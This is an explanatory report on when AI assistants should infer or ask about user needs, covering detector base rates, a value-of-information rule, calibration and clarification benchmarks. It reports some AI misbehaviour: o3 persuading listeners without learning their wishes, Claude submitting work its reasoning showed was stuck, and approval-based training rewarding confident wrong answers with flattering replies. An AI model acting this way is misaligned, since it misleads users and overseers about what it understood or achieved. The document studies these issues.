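Slingshot's model flagged 92% of the users who had a positive screen (its sensitivity) and left 64% of those with a negative screen unflagged (its specificity). Of the users it flagged, 91% had a positive screen. However, about 80% of all users in the test had a positive screen, so flagging everyone would have been right about 80% of the time.

The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common the condition is:

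share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Here p is the proportion of people who have the condition. The table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to groups of 1,000 people.

| People with a positive screen | Correctly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 736 | 64 | 72 | 91% |
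| 300 | 276 | 24 | 252 | 52% |
| 100 | 92 | 8 | 324 | 22% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 356 | 2.5% |

If the travel company ran this model on its customers and 1 in 10 of them had a positive screen, almost four out of five flags would be wrong. The real specificity might differ, because most customers would have milder symptoms than Ash's users. But the model also made errors on mild cases, scoring 10 of the 29 test users with minimal symptoms in the moderate range or higher. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but would miss more people who are depressed.

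The problem is much worse for suicidal intent, which is far rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among a million users, a detector with 99% sensitivity and specificity would find 1,485 of these people and wrongly flag 9,985 others, so about seven out of eight flags would be wrong. For half of the flags to be right, the specificity would have to be about 99.85%.

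The same arithmetic affects the 0.15% estimate. If OpenAI's detection system wrongly flagged 0.1% of users, about 1,000 of those 1,500 people would be false alarms. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures significantly. The estimate also leaves out anyone who was considering suicide but gave no sign of it in what they wrote.

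## Deciding when a system should infer and when it should ask

A booking assistant that can't tell what "whichever flight" means can simply ask. But questions take up the customer's time, and an assistant that asks about everything is hardly better than a booking form. A simple rule weighs the two costs:

ask if (chance of being wrong) × (cost of the mistake) > (cost of the question)

Suppose the customer would need 20 minutes to sort out a wrong booking and one minute to answer a question. If the assistant is 90% confident in its guess, booking without asking loses the customer 0.10 × 20 = 2 minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. At 97% confidence, the average loss is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 minutes, so it should book. The break-even point is 95%.

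How confident an assistant should be before it acts without asking depends on the stakes. Suppose a customer needs one minute to answer a question. If a wrong booking takes two minutes to undo, the assistant should book once it is more than 50% confident. If a wrong booking would waste ten hours, it should be about 99.8% confident first. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticise fixed confidence thresholds for ignoring such differences. They tested a method that weighs the expected benefit of a question against the effort of answering it. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives on four tasks, including flight booking.

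### Questions that don't help

The rule assumes that an answer removes all doubt, but the customer may misremember when the meeting starts. *CAPTURE* (2026) analyses a choice in which the answer itself can be wrong. If the assistant simply follows the answer, the rule becomes:

ask if (chance the guess is wrong − chance the answer is wrong) × (cost of the mistake) > (cost of the question)

If customers answer wrongly 6% of the time, asking lowers a 90% confident assistant's chance of error from 10% to 6%. That saves only 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 minutes on average, so the assistant should go ahead without asking. An assistant that combined the customer's answer with its earlier evidence could do better.

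A question is also useless if every possible answer leads to the same action. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sweet factory whose records contain two outdated prices. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the factory's profit without changing the best recipe, but the true price of maltose does change the recipe, so a planner needs to ask only about maltose. Similarly, the booking assistant needn't ask whether the meeting starts at ten or eleven if the same flight is best for both.

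Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) turned these ideas into a working method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. A language model lists several goals the user might have and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates how a user with each goal would answer a possible question, and estimates how much the answer would improve its next action. It asks the question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

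In a household planning test, this method satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a mistake, it often acted at once, because a correction would be as informative as an answer. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the more they reasoned, which is a bad sign because longer reasoning adds no new information about the user. The users were simulated, so real people might respond differently.

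### When the model's confidence is wrong

The rule works only if the assistant's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, and likewise at other levels. Suppose an assistant reports 97% confidence but is right only 85% of the time when it does so. Under the rule, it books without asking because the expected loss of time is 0.6 minutes, but the actual average loss is 3 minutes. An assistant that reports 90% confidence but is right 99% of the time asks when it should book, taking a minute of the customer's time to save an average of 0.2 minutes.

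No one seems to have directly tested how well calibrated models are about what a particular user wants, but results on related tasks aren't encouraging. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) compared four models' confidence in their recommendations with how often the recommended items existed in the catalogue. Average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100, while the share of items that existed ranged from 39% to 99%. The models were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys, by 24 to 43 percentage points. The study didn't test whether customers wanted the items, but it shows that a model's stated confidence can stay much the same when its accuracy changes a lot.

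Combining several models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a system that pooled several models' judgements was right only 77.7% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%. If a mistake is ten times as bad as asking a question, the rule allows an assistant to go ahead at 90% confidence, where it should be wrong no more than 10% of the time. This system would be wrong 22.3% of the time.

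A model's output probabilities can be a better guide to its accuracy than asking it how sure it is. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that confidence stated in words differed from accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, compared with 3 to 11 points for output probabilities rescaled to match the model's past accuracy.

Even badly calibrated confidence can be useful for ranking guesses. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), models' predictions about individual cases were often consistently too high or too low, but more confident predictions still tended to be more accurate. A travel company could ask a sample of past customers whether they got the flight they wanted. If 85% did when the assistant reported 97% confidence, the company should treat 97% as 85%. It should check each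 kind of trip separately, because the recommendation results suggest that a correction for one kind may not work for another.

### Imagining another person's view

People often try to understand someone by imagining that person's perspective. Eyal, Steffel and Epley tested this approach in 25 experiments (*Perspective Mistaking*, 2018). Participants had to judge emotions from faces and postures, tell fake smiles from real ones, detect lies, or predict a partner's preferences. The researchers told only some of them to imagine the other person's perspective.

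In a separate survey, 68% of people expected the instruction to make participants more accurate. It didn't do so consistently, and overall it made them slightly less accurate, if anything. It also sometimes made them more confident, and someone who is more confident but no more accurate will ask fewer questions than they should.

The instruction made people rely less on their own views, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. People's own views can be quite a good guide to what others prefer. Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which spouses would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had assumed their partner agreed with them completely.

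In the final experiment, people who talked to the other person became more accurate, while people who only imagined that person's perspective did not. We would expect this if the problem is missing information. The booking assistant can't find out about a Tuesday meeting that nobody has mentioned by imagining being the customer.

There is a little similar evidence for language models. *Reading Users' Minds from What They Say* (Zhu, Chong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 infer people's goals from their comments about products. Making the model imagine the user's perspective first did not improve results overall compared with asking it for the goals directly. GPT-4 matched human designers at this task, so a model can sometimes infer goals well when a comment contains enough information. However, the study used only 24 comments, and the models are now old.

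### Persuading people without asking what they want

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Overmark and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, finds out what a listener knows and values when it needs that information to succeed. The model had to persuade a listener to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affected three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust.

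There were nine facts, and the listener was missing four of them. Learning two particular facts would lead the listener to choose the persuader's proposal, but learning all nine would lead to a different choice. The persuader therefore had to reveal the right facts and hold back the others. In half of the conditions, the persuader could see what the listener knew and valued. In the other half, the persuader had to ask or infer this from the conversation.

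In the first experiment, the listener was a program that always chose the best proposal according to its assigned values. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information. In the second, people played the same role, and in the third, people used their own values. The table shows how often the listener chose the persuader's proposal.

| Listener | Could the persuader see what the listener knew and valued? | o3 | People |
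|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Yes | 65% | 22% |
| Program | No | 6% | 29% |
| Person with assigned values | Yes | 66% | 35% |
| Person with assigned values | No | 51% | 34% |
| Person with own values | Yes | 94% | 54% |
| Person with own values | No | 43% | 37% |

When o3 had to find out what the program knew and valued, it did no better than it would have by revealing facts at random, which would persuade the program at most about 7.5% of the time. When o3 already had that information, it succeeded 65% of the time, so it could use the information. People who lacked it asked 6.1 questions per game and revealed 2.5 facts. o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts, often giving away too much.

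o3 hardly needed to ask human listeners questions to persuade them. In the second experiment, when it couldn't see the listener's knowledge and values, it persuaded 51% of listeners while asking an average of 0.4 questions per game. Its lead over human persuaders in that condition could be due to chance, but when it could see that information, its lead was statistically significant in both experiments with human listeners.

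Moore and colleagues then calculated that the program, given the same facts, would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2% of those games. Human listeners may have volunteered what they wanted, or gone along with the persuader when two proposals looked equally good. In the third experiment, o3 could also persuade them to value something differently. o3 didn't need to trick people into bad choices, because listeners in the second experiment never did worse by their assigned values than the program would have.

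The study's 94% score comes from only 18 games, and the researchers excluded more than half of the games in each experiment with human listeners, mostly because the listener's first choice didn't fit their values. A listener who volunteers nothing is also unusual. But the results are a good reason not to treat agreement as proof of understanding. If a customer accepts a flight after hearing six of its advantages, the assistant may still not have identified what they wanted.

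In 600 tasks from Slater and colleagues, set in places such as a hotel and a hospital, GPT-5 had to give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and people around. It completed about 80% of the tasks and did better at producing true beliefs than false ones, though its success varied more from place to place than people's did. The characters obeyed every instruction and only watched what happened, so GPT-5 could work out what they knew without asking, and their wishes didn't matter. The task was therefore more like the conditions in which o3 could see what the listener knew and did well than those in which it failed.

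### Do assistants notice what is missing?

Much recent research on clarifying questions concerns coding agents, because a program can test whether the software does what the client needed. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) put three to five gaps or contradictions into each of 300 coding and database tasks. One task asks how many "quick" pit stops there were in a set of races, without defining "quick". Agents could ask a simulated human, which answered only questions that targeted one of these problems. The table shows the results for database tasks, where success means solving the task in at least one of three attempts.

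| Model | Success with everything supplied | Success when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

On the coding tasks, no model succeeded more than 10% of the time when it had to ask. The two GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude noticed more often, but in many of its failures it submitted its work even though its reasoning showed that it was stuck.

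Newer models do much better when told to ask. For *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real freelance software jobs, each worth at least $4,000. Agents first questioned a simulated client and then wrote the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without asking questions, 49% after asking them and 75% when given the full requirements at the start. The best model tested, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% after asking questions. However, because the agents were told to ask, they avoided much of the difficulty that Trinh and colleagues wanted to measure.

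Models can fail at a task even after learning what the user wants. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user revealed requirements gradually, which roughly halved the success rates of the strongest models. The agents rarely failed only because they hadn't obtained a requirement. They also forgot requirements and introduced bugs as feedback accumulated.

### Asking about the right things

Tang and colleagues tested whether agents ask about facts that affect their plans. Agents had to plan tasks such as delivery routes and staff rotas, using records that left out facts known to a simulated operator. In one task, the operator knows that vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40, but only the first deadline changes the best plan. An agent that had thought about its plan would ask about vehicle 1.

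Four leading models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the similar facts that didn't matter. Their first plans were unworkable on 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts. The test is harder than some real conversations because the operator doesn't answer general questions like "Any other constraints?" A real dispatcher might answer such a question with the fact the agent needs.

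In other ways, real people are less helpful than simulated ones. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After an agent submitted a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would correct it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated operator. The researchers therefore built a simulated operator that behaved more like these people for their main test. Studies with more forthcoming simulated users may overestimate how easily an agent can recover from a mistake by talking to the user.

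### When the user doesn't know either

Sometimes the user can't supply the missing information. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 real conversations with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something the project turned out to need. An agent could have looked at the project and inferred about half of the useful requirements that users added later.

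In one example, a shop owner asks an agent to retry payments that time out. The shop's records show that most of these payments went through, so retrying them would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, so asking about the owner's preferences wouldn't reveal it, and the agent has to read the records.

Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell from 64% with full instructions to 11% with partial ones. The rate for MiMo-v2.6-Pro, the best model with partial instructions, fell from 81% to 28%. Agents often fixed the specific problem but missed the general rule, or ignored evidence in their own test output.

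A customer booking a flight who doesn't know that one of the options lands too late will answer "No" to "Do you mind which one?", so the assistant should check the timetable before asking.

### What training on approval rewards

Reward models learn from people's ratings. If people rate a reply before they find out whether it was right, a confident wrong guess can get as good a rating as a right one, and a clarifying question can get a worse rating than either.

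Suppose the assistant is 85% sure which flight the customer wants. If it books that flight and says "All booked, great choice!", 90 customers out of 100 rate it well, including most of those who will later discover that they have the wrong flight. If it first asks "Does it matter when you land?", only 75 rate it well, because some find the question tiresome. Using the same time estimates as before, booking wastes three minutes on average and asking takes one, but training on these ratings would teach the assistant to book. Collecting the ratings after the trip would reduce the problem, because customers with the wrong flight would then rate it lower.

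In a recent persuasion experiment, o3 persuaded 51% of listeners while asking them almost nothing, which suggests that a model can please people without understanding them well. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 may have learned during training that saying more tends to earn a reward. This is only a guess, because they didn't compare a model trained on approval with one trained differently.

Trinh and colleagues tested the effect of rewarding questions. They trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, the model also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks that it hadn't seen before. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa.

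Models may therefore fail to ask partly because their usual training doesn't reward asking. But training that does reward it needs a list of the gaps in every task. Trinh and colleagues had such a list because their annotators created the gaps. A travel company has no such list for a customer who writes "whichever", so it would have to find out from real customers which questions were worth asking.
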